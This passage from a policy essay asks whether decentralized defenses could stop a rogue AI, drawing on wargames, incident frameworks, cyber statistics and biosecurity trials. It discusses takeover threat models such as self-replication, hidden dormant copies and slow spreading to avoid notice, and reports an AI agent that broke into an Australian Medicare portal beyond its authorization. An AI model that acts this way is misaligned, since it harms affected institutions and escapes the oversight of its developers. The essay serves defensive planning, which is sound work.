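| Biology | Strongly favors offense | Rapid design of new pathogens | Faster detection and countermeasures |
| Computer networks | Moderately favors offense | Automated discovery of flaws, self-replication | Proofs of security, automated repair |
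| Mass persuasion | Unclear, perhaps offense | Propaganda in great volume | Automated checking of claims |
| Persuasion of individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to one person's weaknesses | AI advisers that notice manipulation |
| Physical attack | Depends on context | Better drones, new weapons | Surveillance, hardened infrastructure |
| Economic influence | Uncertain | Acquisition of money and resources | Occupying the same niches first |

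None of the ratings favors defense. The same researchers argued that an attacker needs to win in only one domain, if winning there is enough for a takeover. Layers of imperfect protection help only if the attacker has to pass through several of them. An AI that persuaded one person to connect it to a weapon of mass destruction could avoid most of the layers.

Whether rogue AI could be stopped without a single controller depends almost entirely on whether winning in one domain is enough for it to take over. Breaking into every computer in a country would be a disaster, but it would not be a takeover if people could still run the power stations by hand and replace the computers. Defenders can therefore make progress without winning in any domain, by making defeat in one domain survivable. Biology may be the exception, because an AI with a sufficiently deadly pathogen might not need to succeed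 anywhere else.

### What attackers must get right

In 2009 the security specialist Richard Bejtlich pointed out that a defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder, so an intruder who wants to stay in a network must avoid every mistake. Larger operations also leave more signs. His point reverses an argument often made by people who think defense is hopeless, which is that an attacker has to be lucky only once while the defender has to be lucky always.

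Suppose that a takeover requires *n* steps, and that defenders have an independent chance *d* of catching each one. The attacker gets through all of them unnoticed with probability

(1 − *d*)^*n*.

As a hypothetical example, if *d* is 10 percent, an attack with 5 steps stays secret 59 percent of the time, and one with 20 steps only 12 percent of the time. Defenders therefore benefit from anything that adds steps to an attack, even if they get no better at detecting each step.

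This reasoning has limits. Detecting an attack is useless if nobody can act before it is over. Failure may also be less of a setback for a rogue AI than for a person, because a program may have other copies that can try again, while a burglar in prison cannot. With a 12 percent chance of success each time, ten independent attempts would give it about a 72 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, because each failure warns defenders, though only those who hear about it.

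Two RAND researchers, Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater, have proposed lengthening a rogue AI's path by designing infrastructure so that the reliable lines of attack run up against physical or mathematical limits, which even a superintelligence cannot break. The AI would then have to use methods that often fail or attract notice, such as persuading people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* builds on this idea and gives two examples. Robots could be designed to stop working unless they regularly receive cryptographic authorization from infrastructure that people control. Power stations could have a manual shutdown that no network command can override, with more than one person needed to restart them.

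*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that infrastructure able to withstand a superintelligence would also withstand an obedient one used by a criminal, a hostile state or a company trying to seize power. Even openly released models would then no longer be an existential danger, which would come very close to defensive stability.

Someone would also have to list every assumption on which human control depends and then secure each one. This would be an enormous job, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* says it is unclear which organization could do it. Some of the measures could also centralize power. If one body issued the authorization for every robot in the world, it could disable them all. Separate issuers in each country would avoid this but give attackers more targets.

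### A rehearsal in Washington

Governments have little real experience of fighting rogue AI, so some of the best evidence on how they might respond comes from games. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise that began in the spring of 2025. About 50 people, including current and former US officials and policy analysts, played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security.

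The game opened after a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work closely with China to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both. In every run, players wanted to set up a private channel to China before any such crisis.

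The players also found that they lacked the means to carry out their own decisions. The government had little ability to shut down particular machines, did not know which were most vulnerable, and depended on network owners for information. Players in one run noted that the AI would probably have compromised the telecommunications they needed to coordinate a response. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as the scenario described.

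That last judgment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the designers had written the spread into the story. They also chose the week before attribution, so it doesn't show how long attribution would really take. But the missing capabilities were real, since the players had to assume present-day vulnerabilities. A controller might have the authority to shut machines down, but would still need the same list of machines and working telephones.

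The players identified some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure. If operators are allowed to take these steps immediately, a slow investigation does less harm.

### Last resorts

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered what the United States could do alone, at short notice, against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. The paper is in one respect a poor fit for the question of decentralized defense, because it leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center. But it shows which options would remain if local measures had failed.

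One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. Ordinary buildings would shield much of the equipment inside them. Other nuclear powers might mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate. The pulses could also cripple the power grid that people would need to keep fighting, while leaving the AI with shielded machines and backups.

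Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer examined interfering with the systems that route traffic and look up addresses, and physically disconnecting major exchange points and undersea cables. The address system looks like the easiest target, since only twelve organizations run its root servers and nine are headquartered in the United States. But a capable AI might not need it, and other computers could keep using stored addresses for about a day. Disconnecting the 10 or 20 largest exchanges would probably disrupt most traffic, but not all of it. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt it down without the internet.

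The remaining option is to release specialized AI, either to compete with the rogue system for computing power or to find and delete it. Nobody has built AI for this purpose, and it could itself escape control. Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to work reliably, so prevention and planning before a crisis matter most.

Engineers made the internet redundant so that no accident or government could easily turn it off. The same redundancy would protect a rogue AI that had spread through it. A single controller would face this problem too, because legal authority over the world's networks would not give it a way to shut them all down. But a controller might be better at stopping an AI before it spreads.

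Whether rogue AI could be stopped without a single controller depends largely on how early the response comes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 covers measures that affect at most a single data center. Class 1 covers serious restrictions on infrastructure, such as closing groups of data centers or dividing up a network. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of power and production, which could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Existing companies and agencies could carry out class 0 measures, and one government might manage many class 1 measures on its own territory. Class 2 would require coordination and authority very similar to a single controller's.

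The framework also distinguishes accidents from adversaries. When AI systems interact too quickly for people to follow, as in a stock-market crash, automatic circuit breakers can disconnect them and allow a quick restart. These breakers need no central command and resemble safety devices that markets, power grids and nuclear plants already use. An adversary adapts, so defenders must escalate step by step and keep each restriction in place until they confirm that it worked.

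Even if defenders stopped such an adversary, it might keep dormant copies hidden on consumer devices and start again when the networks came back, having learned from its first attempt. The framework therefore requires defenders to eliminate the threat before lifting restrictions, which could keep essential systems offline for a long time. It leaves detection and verification out of its scope, although a class 2 shutdown would require very high confidence that the threat was real. So it offers a plan for what to do once people know what is happening, but the RAND players had trouble working that out.

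*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, doubts that the danger would ever end. It defines a "state of vulnerability" as a condition in which at least one advanced AI system has, or could acquire, enough capabilities, resources and permissions for a single trigger to cause a loss of control. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Complete safety would require ruling out every unknown way such a system could fail, which nobody has done for any complex technology. Apollo concludes that a completely safe world is highly implausible and that nobody could credibly verify one.

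Defensive stability does not require perfect AI systems. Apollo distinguishes a bounded loss of control, which causes great damage but which people can still contain, from a strict one, which ends in human extinction. A certifier would only have to show that failures are unlikely to go beyond the bounded kind. Apollo's warning still applies, because each new model or permission changes the risk and could make that finding out of date.

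This work suggests that decentralized defenders have a fair chance of stopping a rogue system while it still depends on a few identifiable data centers. Once it has spread worldwide and can operate without people, neither they nor a single controller has a reliable way to stop it. Defensive stability is therefore possible only if defenders can usually act before a rogue system reaches that point.

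### Eighty-eight days in Australia

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model, running without the safeguards used in the company's public products, broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

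| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to its discovery by OpenAI | June 19 to August 12 at the latest | At most 54 days |
| From discovery to notice | August 12 or earlier to September 10 | At least 29 days |
| From notice to someone reading it | September 10 to 11 | About 36 hours |
| From reading to confirmation | September 11 to 15 | 4 days |

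The agency confirmed the flaw in its portal 88 days after the breach. OpenAI accounted for 83 of those days. The company discovered the breach only because it was reviewing old training and evaluation runs after another incident, in July, involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI gave notice in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

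The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach only nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny reports that the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22. The next day, the prime minister disclosed the breach at the United Nations.

These delays do not measure how fast people could have reacted in an emergency. OpenAI waited partly because it wanted to finish investigating before giving a full account, and it has since acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also apologized for its models' unauthorized access. According to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would report incidents immediately.

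The case was in some ways an easy one because the agent was not trying to hide from its developer or take over anything. OpenAI owned the model, kept records of its actions and had the legal right to stop it, but detection still took weeks. An escaped system would leave no complete record with its developer, and an agency waiting for an email would not receive one.

### Clocks that an inspector could check

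None of these sources proposes a test for handover, but their evidence suggests one. Let *t*₁ be the time that defenders take to detect an incident, *t*₂ the time to attribute it, *t*₃ the time to notify someone with the authority to act, and *t*₄ the time to shut down the machines involved. Let *S* be the time before the system has spread too far for a targeted shutdown to work. If these steps follow one another, defenders succeed when

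*t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + *t*₄ < *S*.

Delay matters because a rogue system could copy itself while defenders prepare a response. In a hypothetical case where one copy doubles every 12 hours, there would be 4 copies after a day and 16,384 after a week. After 54 days, continued doubling would imply more copies than there are computers in the world. Such fast growth would be easier to notice, so a rogue system might spread more slowly to avoid attention.

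To measure time to detection, inspectors should have authorized testers release harmless agents at known times, then record how long defenders take to find each one and which ones they never find. Records of past incidents are not enough on their own, because they leave out everything that nobody noticed. The same tests can measure attribution, and should count wrong answers as well as slow ones, because a wrong answer would have led the RAND players to act against China. The tests should also include periods when no agents are released, to show how often defenders raise a false alarm. False alarms matter because an operator who has shut down a hospital's network for nothing will hesitate next time.

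Notification is the easiest step to measure and probably the cheapest to improve. The measured time should end when the message reaches someone who can act on it, since an email can sit unread. A legal duty to report within hours, with a staffed contact point in every country, requires no single controller. To measure shutdown, inspectors can run drills and record how long it takes to isolate a chosen data center and how many machines the authorities can't locate. *t*₂ drops out of the sum where the law lets operators isolate suspicious machines before anyone knows who is responsible.

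Averages would be misleading because a rogue system needs only one slow company or country. A certifier should therefore look at the slowest responders and the incidents that took longest.

*S* is harder to estimate because it depends on how capable the attacker is and how much computing power it can reach. Evaluators could test how quickly current models copy themselves across a closed network, but the next model might be faster. Since a certifier can measure the left side of the inequality fairly well but must guess at the right side, the requirement should leave a wide margin.

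A society must also be able to survive its own response. Let *R* be the time that essential services can run without outside networks or AI, and *C* the time that defenders need to remove the threat and restore the systems they have shut down. The response is tolerable only if *R* is greater than *C*. Suppose hospitals and food distributors can manage for three days, but the cleanup takes three weeks. Leaders will then either refuse to order the shutdown or cause a second disaster by ordering it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* argues that leaders are more likely to act when they know the country can withstand the harm, and suggests preparing food supplies first.

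Governments can measure *R* by disconnecting services from AI in planned exercises, one region at a time. They would have to repeat the exercises often, because staff who rely on AI lose the skill of working by hand. *R* is also useful in a gradual takeover, where detection and notification times may be impossible to measure because no single event marks the beginning. A country that regularly shows it can run its hospitals, grid and food supply without AI can still decide to switch the AI off, even if it notices the danger late.

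## What would show that cyber defenses are strong enough?

Detection and shutdown times measure how quickly people can respond once rogue AI is loose, but how far it gets also depends on how hard computers are to break into. Security companies publish many statistics each year on breaches, software flaws and repair times. An organization can use most of these to decide what to buy, but few measure whether the internet as a whole is getting safer.

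In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) writes that people constantly ask him whether attackers or defenders are winning, and he can give only a vague answer. He recommends a Columbia University project as the first framework for measuring how everyone is doing collectively. Healey and Jain (2025) describe the framework and the data they have found for it in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*

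### Signs that defenders are winning

Healey and Jain define winning as shifting advantages away from attackers and making the shift last. An earlier presentation of the project, *Is Defense Winning?* (Healey, Jain and Dab, 2024), uses a scale with five positions. At one end, even advanced defenders struggle to stop basic attacks. At the other, attackers have great difficulty achieving even simple goals against poorly funded organizations. The US government's goal is one step short of that, where attackers can still succeed, but unpredictably and usually at high cost. Reaching that goal would be a fine result against ordinary crime, but it would not be defensive stability if an occasional successful attack could do irreversible damage.

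The project sorts its indicators into threat (what attackers do), vulnerability (how weak their targets are) and consequence (how much harm results). For each indicator, Healey and Jain ask what defenders would expect to see if the advantage were shifting toward defense.

| Group | Indicator | Direction if defenders are winning | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Difficulty of the methods attackers have to use | Up | Up since 2021 |
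| Threat | Time before defenders detect an intruder | Down | From over 400 days in 2011 to about 12 |
| Threat | Number and price of previously unknown flaws used in attacks | Up | Both apparently up |
| Vulnerability | Share of applications without a common serious flaw | Up | 32 percent in 2020, 52 percent in 2025 |
| Vulnerability | Median time to repair a serious flaw | Down | 112 days in 2017, 37 in 2024 |
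| Vulnerability | Unsupported code in critical infrastructure | Down | No figures given |
| Consequence | Number of incidents | Down | 6.5 times as many reported per quarter as in 2008 |
| Consequence | Median loss per incident | Down | 15 times as high as in 2008 |
| Consequence | Deaths | Down | No solid data |

Healey and Jain expect zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them, to become both more common and more expensive when defenders do well, because attackers who can no longer use old flaws have to find or buy new ones. The increase Google observed in 2023, to 97 zero-days, over 50 percent more than in 2022, is therefore not necessarily bad news. The price is probably more informative than the count. If zero-days became more common because attackers had found a cheaper way to discover them, the price should fall. AI could have this effect,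 so a certifier should treat a falling price as a warning even if the other threat indicators are improving.

Healey and Jain found encouraging trends in threat and vulnerability, but not in consequences. A typical firm is 3.7 times as likely to have an incident as it was in 2008, and the median loss has grown nearly eightfold relative to revenue. One explanation they offer is that pressure on criminals drives the weakest groups out of business and leaves fewer but more dangerous ones. If so, attacks could become harder for the average attacker even as the best attackers, who matter most for defensive stability, become more dangerous.

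Averages also hide a gap between large and small companies. Companies with more than $1 billion in revenue are a third less likely to suffer an incident than in 2008, while small businesses are twice as likely as they were then. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) expects attacks to increase dramatically in the near future and focuses on the firms that lag behind their peers. A rogue AI looking for computers to run on might find a thousand poorly defended offices as useful as one well-defended bank, so a certifier should report results for the weakest organizations separately.

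Several threat indicators don't apply to rogue AI. Lower profits, distrust between gangs and trouble finding recruits are good evidence that criminals are struggling, but a misaligned system needs no recruits and may not care about profit.

The project also measures trends, which can help a government decide where to spend money, but a certifier needs to know whether defenses have reached a sufficient level. For example, the time before defenders detect an intruder can fall from 400 days to 12 and still be too long if they need to detect it within one day. Healey and colleagues describe their indicators as "good enough for now" for public policy and concede that rigor is not yet possible, and perhaps never will be.

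### Eighteen arguments and no single answer

AI could reverse any of these trends. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collects nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then considers how AI might change each one.

| Arguments that attackers have the advantage | Arguments that defenders have the advantage |
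|---|---|
| They need only one success | Attackers must get through every layer of defense |
| They choose whom to attack | Defenders decide how their networks are built |
| They choose when to attack | Defenders can observe their own networks |
| They choose their goals | Attacks take time |
| Targets are easy to find | Defenders can add resources locally |
| Defenders' systems have to stay reliable | Defenders can recover |
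| Defenders have more bureaucracy | Defenders outnumber attackers |
| Defenses have systematic weaknesses | Attackers risk escalating the conflict |
| Defenses have weaknesses that affect whole systems | Attackers lack legitimacy |

Lohn examined 48 propositions about what makes cyber conflict distinctive and identified 44 ways he expects AI to affect it. He concluded that the subject has too many sides for a single answer. He also doubts that anyone could usefully define a single offense-defense balance for cyberspace, where estimates of the cost of an offensive operation vary by six orders of magnitude.

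A CSET summary for policymakers gives examples of how AI could help or hurt cyber defense. AI will make networks larger and more complex, but it may also reduce the number of connections that defenders have to monitor. It could replace people in tasks where they make predictable mistakes, but AI components often have weaknesses of their own, and removing manual controls could make it harder to keep operating during an attack. According to the summary, defenders could gain more than attackers if AI performs defensive tasks reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws. A certifier can check whether defenders are keeping up.

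Cost might prevent defenders from using advanced AI to protect all their software. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, points out that older automated security tools cost very little to run, so defenders could use them everywhere. Running an advanced AI model costs money every time, and the best results increasingly require long runs. A defender's bill therefore grows with the amount of software it has to protect, while an attacker can concentrate its spending on a small part of that software.

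Suppose a thorough search costs $10,000 per program and a group of hospitals relies on 2,000 programs (both numbers are invented). Searching all of them would cost the hospitals $20 million, while an attacker could search five for $50,000. If a better model cost ten times as much to run, the hospitals would need $200 million and the attacker would need $500,000, which a successful criminal gang could still pay.

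The hospitals could avoid much of this expense by sharing it. Most of their programs also run in thousands of other organizations, and its maker needs to search each one only once for everyone to benefit. Withers argues that defenders can also pool information, while attackers have to work in secret. He reports that the price of any given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. Rising costs are therefore a problem mainly at the frontier of AI capability and for software that only one organization uses.

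Withers says he devotes more space to the dangers than to the benefits because a shift toward attackers would be so destabilizing, not because the evidence for it is stronger. When he wrote, AI systems that could carry out an entire attack by themselves were still speculative. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders, one of them at a median cost of $168.

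His argument suggests an indicator that Healey and Jain's framework lacks. A certifier could ask what share of critical software has been searched by defenders, using the best available models, at least as thoroughly as an attacker with a stated budget could search it.

### A hundred thousand flaws

Security researchers record publicly known software flaws in a shared catalog called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, whose entries are called CVEs. The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 as of November 13, according to KIberblick's German news report *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, about twice its total of 48,150 for all of 2025.

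The increase could mean that software has become much worse, or that people have become much better at finding old flaws. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to people searching with AI. As in the example of the invented program with 100 flaws, better searching helps defenders only if they fix enough of the flaws it finds. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, also lists an administrative cause, which is that more organizations may now issue CVE numbers.

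To separate these causes, a certifier could run the same AI model, with the same budget, on new code and on code from five years ago. If the new code had more flaws per thousand lines, software would be getting worse. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) breaks the counts down by reporting organization, which could help remove the effect of new participants.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) also reports that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of the flaws. This figure is the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in a period divided by the number of CVEs published in that period. The percentage fell from 2.7 in late 2023 to 1.4 in the first half of 2026. The number of exploited flaws still grew by 10 percent from one half-year to the next, and the percentage fell only because the number of CVEs grew by 45 percent.

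A certifier should look at the number of exploited flaws rather than their share of the catalog, because thousands of unused flaws do nothing to protect a victim from one that attackers can use. If 1.4 percent applies to all 100,222 entries, attackers had exploited about 1,400 flaws by mid-November. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 to its list in all of 2025.

The share also depends on the definition. When VulnCheck counted only the 2025 CVEs that attackers had exploited by the end of that year, it got 1 percent. Such figures for recent flaws are likely to rise, because attackers have had less time to exploit them. The Google Threat Intelligence Group used a narrower count in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) and found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in The Record). The two organizations'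 counts differ widely, but both found an increase.

### Who repairs what AI finds?

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic's records are one of the few public sources on what happens after AI finds a flaw.

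On November 2, Anthropic's ledger listed 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers. By these figures, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them. In the eight weeks before November 2, the ledger gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

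The total of 37,966 is a poor measure of how many flaws there are. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines "candidates" as every crash or suspected flaw that Claude, its AI model, produced before anyone checked it, and the total appears to include many of these. Some reports turn out to be wrong or trivial. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine.

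The 217 fixes are also an undercount. Anthropic (2026) lists 629 known patches on a separate dashboard with the same date. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco may also repair their own products without appearing in the public records (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). Coopersmith (2026) recorded the dashboard's May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so figures from two dates can be compared.

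| Date in 2026 | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known patches | Share patched | Without a known patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,596 | 97 | 6 percent | 1,499 |
| November 2 | 5,087 | 629 | 12 percent | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day over that period, and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. VulnCheck's and Anthropic's counts of repairs differ by a factor of three, but defenders are falling behind on either count.

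Large companies are struggling as well as volunteers. A ProPublica investigation into Microsoft, republished by Techdirt in August 2026, reported that Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in the company's collaboration software, SharePoint, in April alone. In May, a manager told colleagues that the model was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. In an update on Glasswing that month, Anthropic likewise identified the bottleneck for its own findings as people's capacity to check reports and to write and distribute patches.

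VulnCheck also criticizes the rise in duplicates in the ledger, from two in September to more than 1,600. It had warned that if findings wait too long, somebody else will discover the same flaws. A certifier could still use the duplicates to estimate how many flaws everyone has missed, if the searches were independent.

### How long flaws stay open

The time that flaws stay open is a better indicator than their number. When reports arrive at a steady rate, the average number of open flaws, *N*, equals the number reported per day, *r*, multiplied by the average number of days to repair one, *T*:

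*N* = *rT*.

According to Greig, monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. To keep that rise from increasing the number of open flaws, defenders would have to cut the average repair time by 53 percent. A rise in disclosures need not be alarming, because if searchers report twice as many flaws and maintainers repair them four times as fast, the number of open flaws falls by half.

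Repair time is most informative when compared with the time attackers take to exploit a flaw. Healey and Jain cite data from the security-testing company Cobalt showing that the median time to resolve a serious flaw fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024. Google found that attackers took 63 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw in 2018 and five in 2023. Healey and Jain regard the drop in attackers' time as a good sign, because faster patching may be forcing attackers to hurry.

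The Cobalt and Google figures together suggest that a serious flaw may stay open for about a month after attackers can use it, which should concern a certifier. The comparison is rough because Cobalt measures flaws that its testers find, while Google measures flaws that attackers exploit. Garrity found a much longer median of 80 days between publication and known exploitation in the first half of 2026, but that figure includes older flaws. Garrity's median was 120 days in 2025, so his data, like Google's, indicate that attackers are getting faster.

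AI could make attacks even faster. Google's researchers think attackers may be using it to compare software before and after a patch, work out what the patch fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. Publishing a patch would then help attackers target organizations that are slow to install it. A certifier should therefore measure the time until nearly every exposed machine has the patch, not just the time until its release. Companies such as VulnCheck already scan the internet for vulnerable machines, so outsiders can do part of this work, but machines inside private networks would require inspections.

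The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already recommends patching some flaws within three days, for example when there is evidence that attackers are exploiting them. Another natural deadline is the day the finder makes a flaw public. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027. The share of those flaws that maintainers fix within that period would be easy to publish.

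Companies could make their repair times look better by labeling difficult flaws as minor or registering them late. An independent body should assign the severity and measure repair time from when the finder first reports the flaw. Even if companies reported honestly and patched very quickly, they would not prevent some attacks. Garrity found that 23 percent of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE appeared.

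### Proofs instead of counts

Formal verification could protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. Engineers state a property mathematically, such as that a program never reads memory it isn't allowed to use. They then prove that the program has this property for every input the proof covers, whereas testing even a million inputs cannot rule out a failure on the next one. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it, even if that was an AI.

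Proofs are attractive for a handover condition because a better attacker cannot make a valid proof false by searching harder. Most other evidence about cyber defenses can become outdated when a more capable model appears.

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic worked with a partner, Theorem, on the project. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before it could complete a proof.

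Each proof has narrow limits. Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library that works with RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover larger inputs, multi-threaded programs, or later versions of the code, which could introduce new flaws.

Healey and Jain report that memory errors account for 70 percent of the flaws Microsoft fixes, so preventing all of them would still leave the other 30 percent. A program without memory errors can let the wrong person log in if nobody thought to state and prove a rule against it. It can also correctly use a weak cipher, which became more worrying when Anthropic and OpenAI reported cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026. Proofs about software also can't stop an employee from giving a password to a persuasive AI.

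A certifier would therefore need to know which properties engineers had proved, for what share of critical software, and whether organizations were running the verified versions. The number 123 is impressive as a measure of progress, but turning it into a share would require an agreed list of the code that essential services depend on.

### Candidate thresholds

A handover condition could use several thresholds based on these indicators. Healey and Jain propose detection in under 24 hours as a possible global goal, and the three-day limit comes from CISA's guidance. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

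| Candidate threshold | Available data |
|---|---|
| Defenders detect intrusions within 24 hours on average, including at small organizations | Good data on trends, with one source giving about 12 days; less on the slowest organizations |
| 99 percent of exposed machines receive the patch for an exploited flaw within three days | Partial data from repair times and internet scans |
| The backlog of confirmed serious flaws shrinks for two years while searching increases | Partial data; Anthropic's backlog, which includes flaws of all severities, is growing |
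| Losses from incidents fall relative to revenue for five years, at small firms as well as large ones | Long-run data, which show losses rising |
| Proofs of memory safety cover 90 percent of the code that essential services expose to the internet | Individual proofs, but no measured share |
| Testers with the best AI and $1 million succeed against fewer than one in 1,000 randomly chosen organizations | No suitable data |

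The best data are on detection times and losses, and they show that the world does not meet those two thresholds today. But the data include no irreversible catastrophes, so they cannot show that meeting the thresholds would prevent one.

Trials against randomly chosen organizations would provide more direct evidence, but a certifier would need about 3,000 independent trials with no successful attack to be 95 percent confident that attackers succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. The organizations would also have to agree to let testers attack systems that their patients or customers depend on.

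## What would show that biological defenses are strong enough?

A software company can send a patch to all its customers within hours, but a vaccine takes far longer to reach people. Companies must develop and manufacture it, regulators must approve it, and health workers must deliver it, all while the infection spreads. Biology may also be the domain where an attacker needs to succeed only once. A certifier should therefore examine biological defenses especially closely.

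These defenses come in layers, and each layer suggests an indicator. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse dangerous orders. If a pathogen gets out anyway, laboratories can detect it early, protective equipment and clean indoor air can slow its spread, and vaccines or drugs can eventually end the epidemic.

### Why biology seems to favor attackers

The researchers who rated offense and defense by domain in 2025 thought biology strongly favors offense. One reason is that attackers can move faster than defenders. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes in its 2026 strategy *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* a coming period in which many people will be able to carry out a biological attack before the world has built its defenses. Vaccines and protective equipment will take years to develop and deploy even if AI speeds up the research, because they have to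 reach billions of people. Attackers don't need anyone's approval, and their materials are getting cheaper. IFP estimates that genetic material that cost $300,000 in 2002 now costs less than $1,000.

Attackers may also need less skill than before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) cites a study in which an AI model outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting virology lab work. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that capabilities once limited to state programs are becoming available to many others.

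Some of the relevant AI tools are already beyond anyone's control. According to a survey that Bengio and colleagues cite, 23 percent of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and 61.5 percent of those are fully open source. Another survey of 375 tools found that only 3 percent had any safeguards. A controller could restrict new models, but it could not recall copies that people have already downloaded, so defenses against those tools have to work in the physical world whether or not there is a controller.

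The evidence that AI already helps attackers is mixed. Some experts think the need for equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures still stops most novices. Bengio and colleagues report that one developer's study found AI helped substantially with harmless stand-ins for weapons work, while earlier studies found little or no help. Researchers can't safely or legally test actual weapons work, and governments often classify what they know.

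### A trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of the question is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked without guidance on harmless laboratory tasks that require some of the same skills as dangerous work.

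Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759).

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they later pooled data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before getting stuck.

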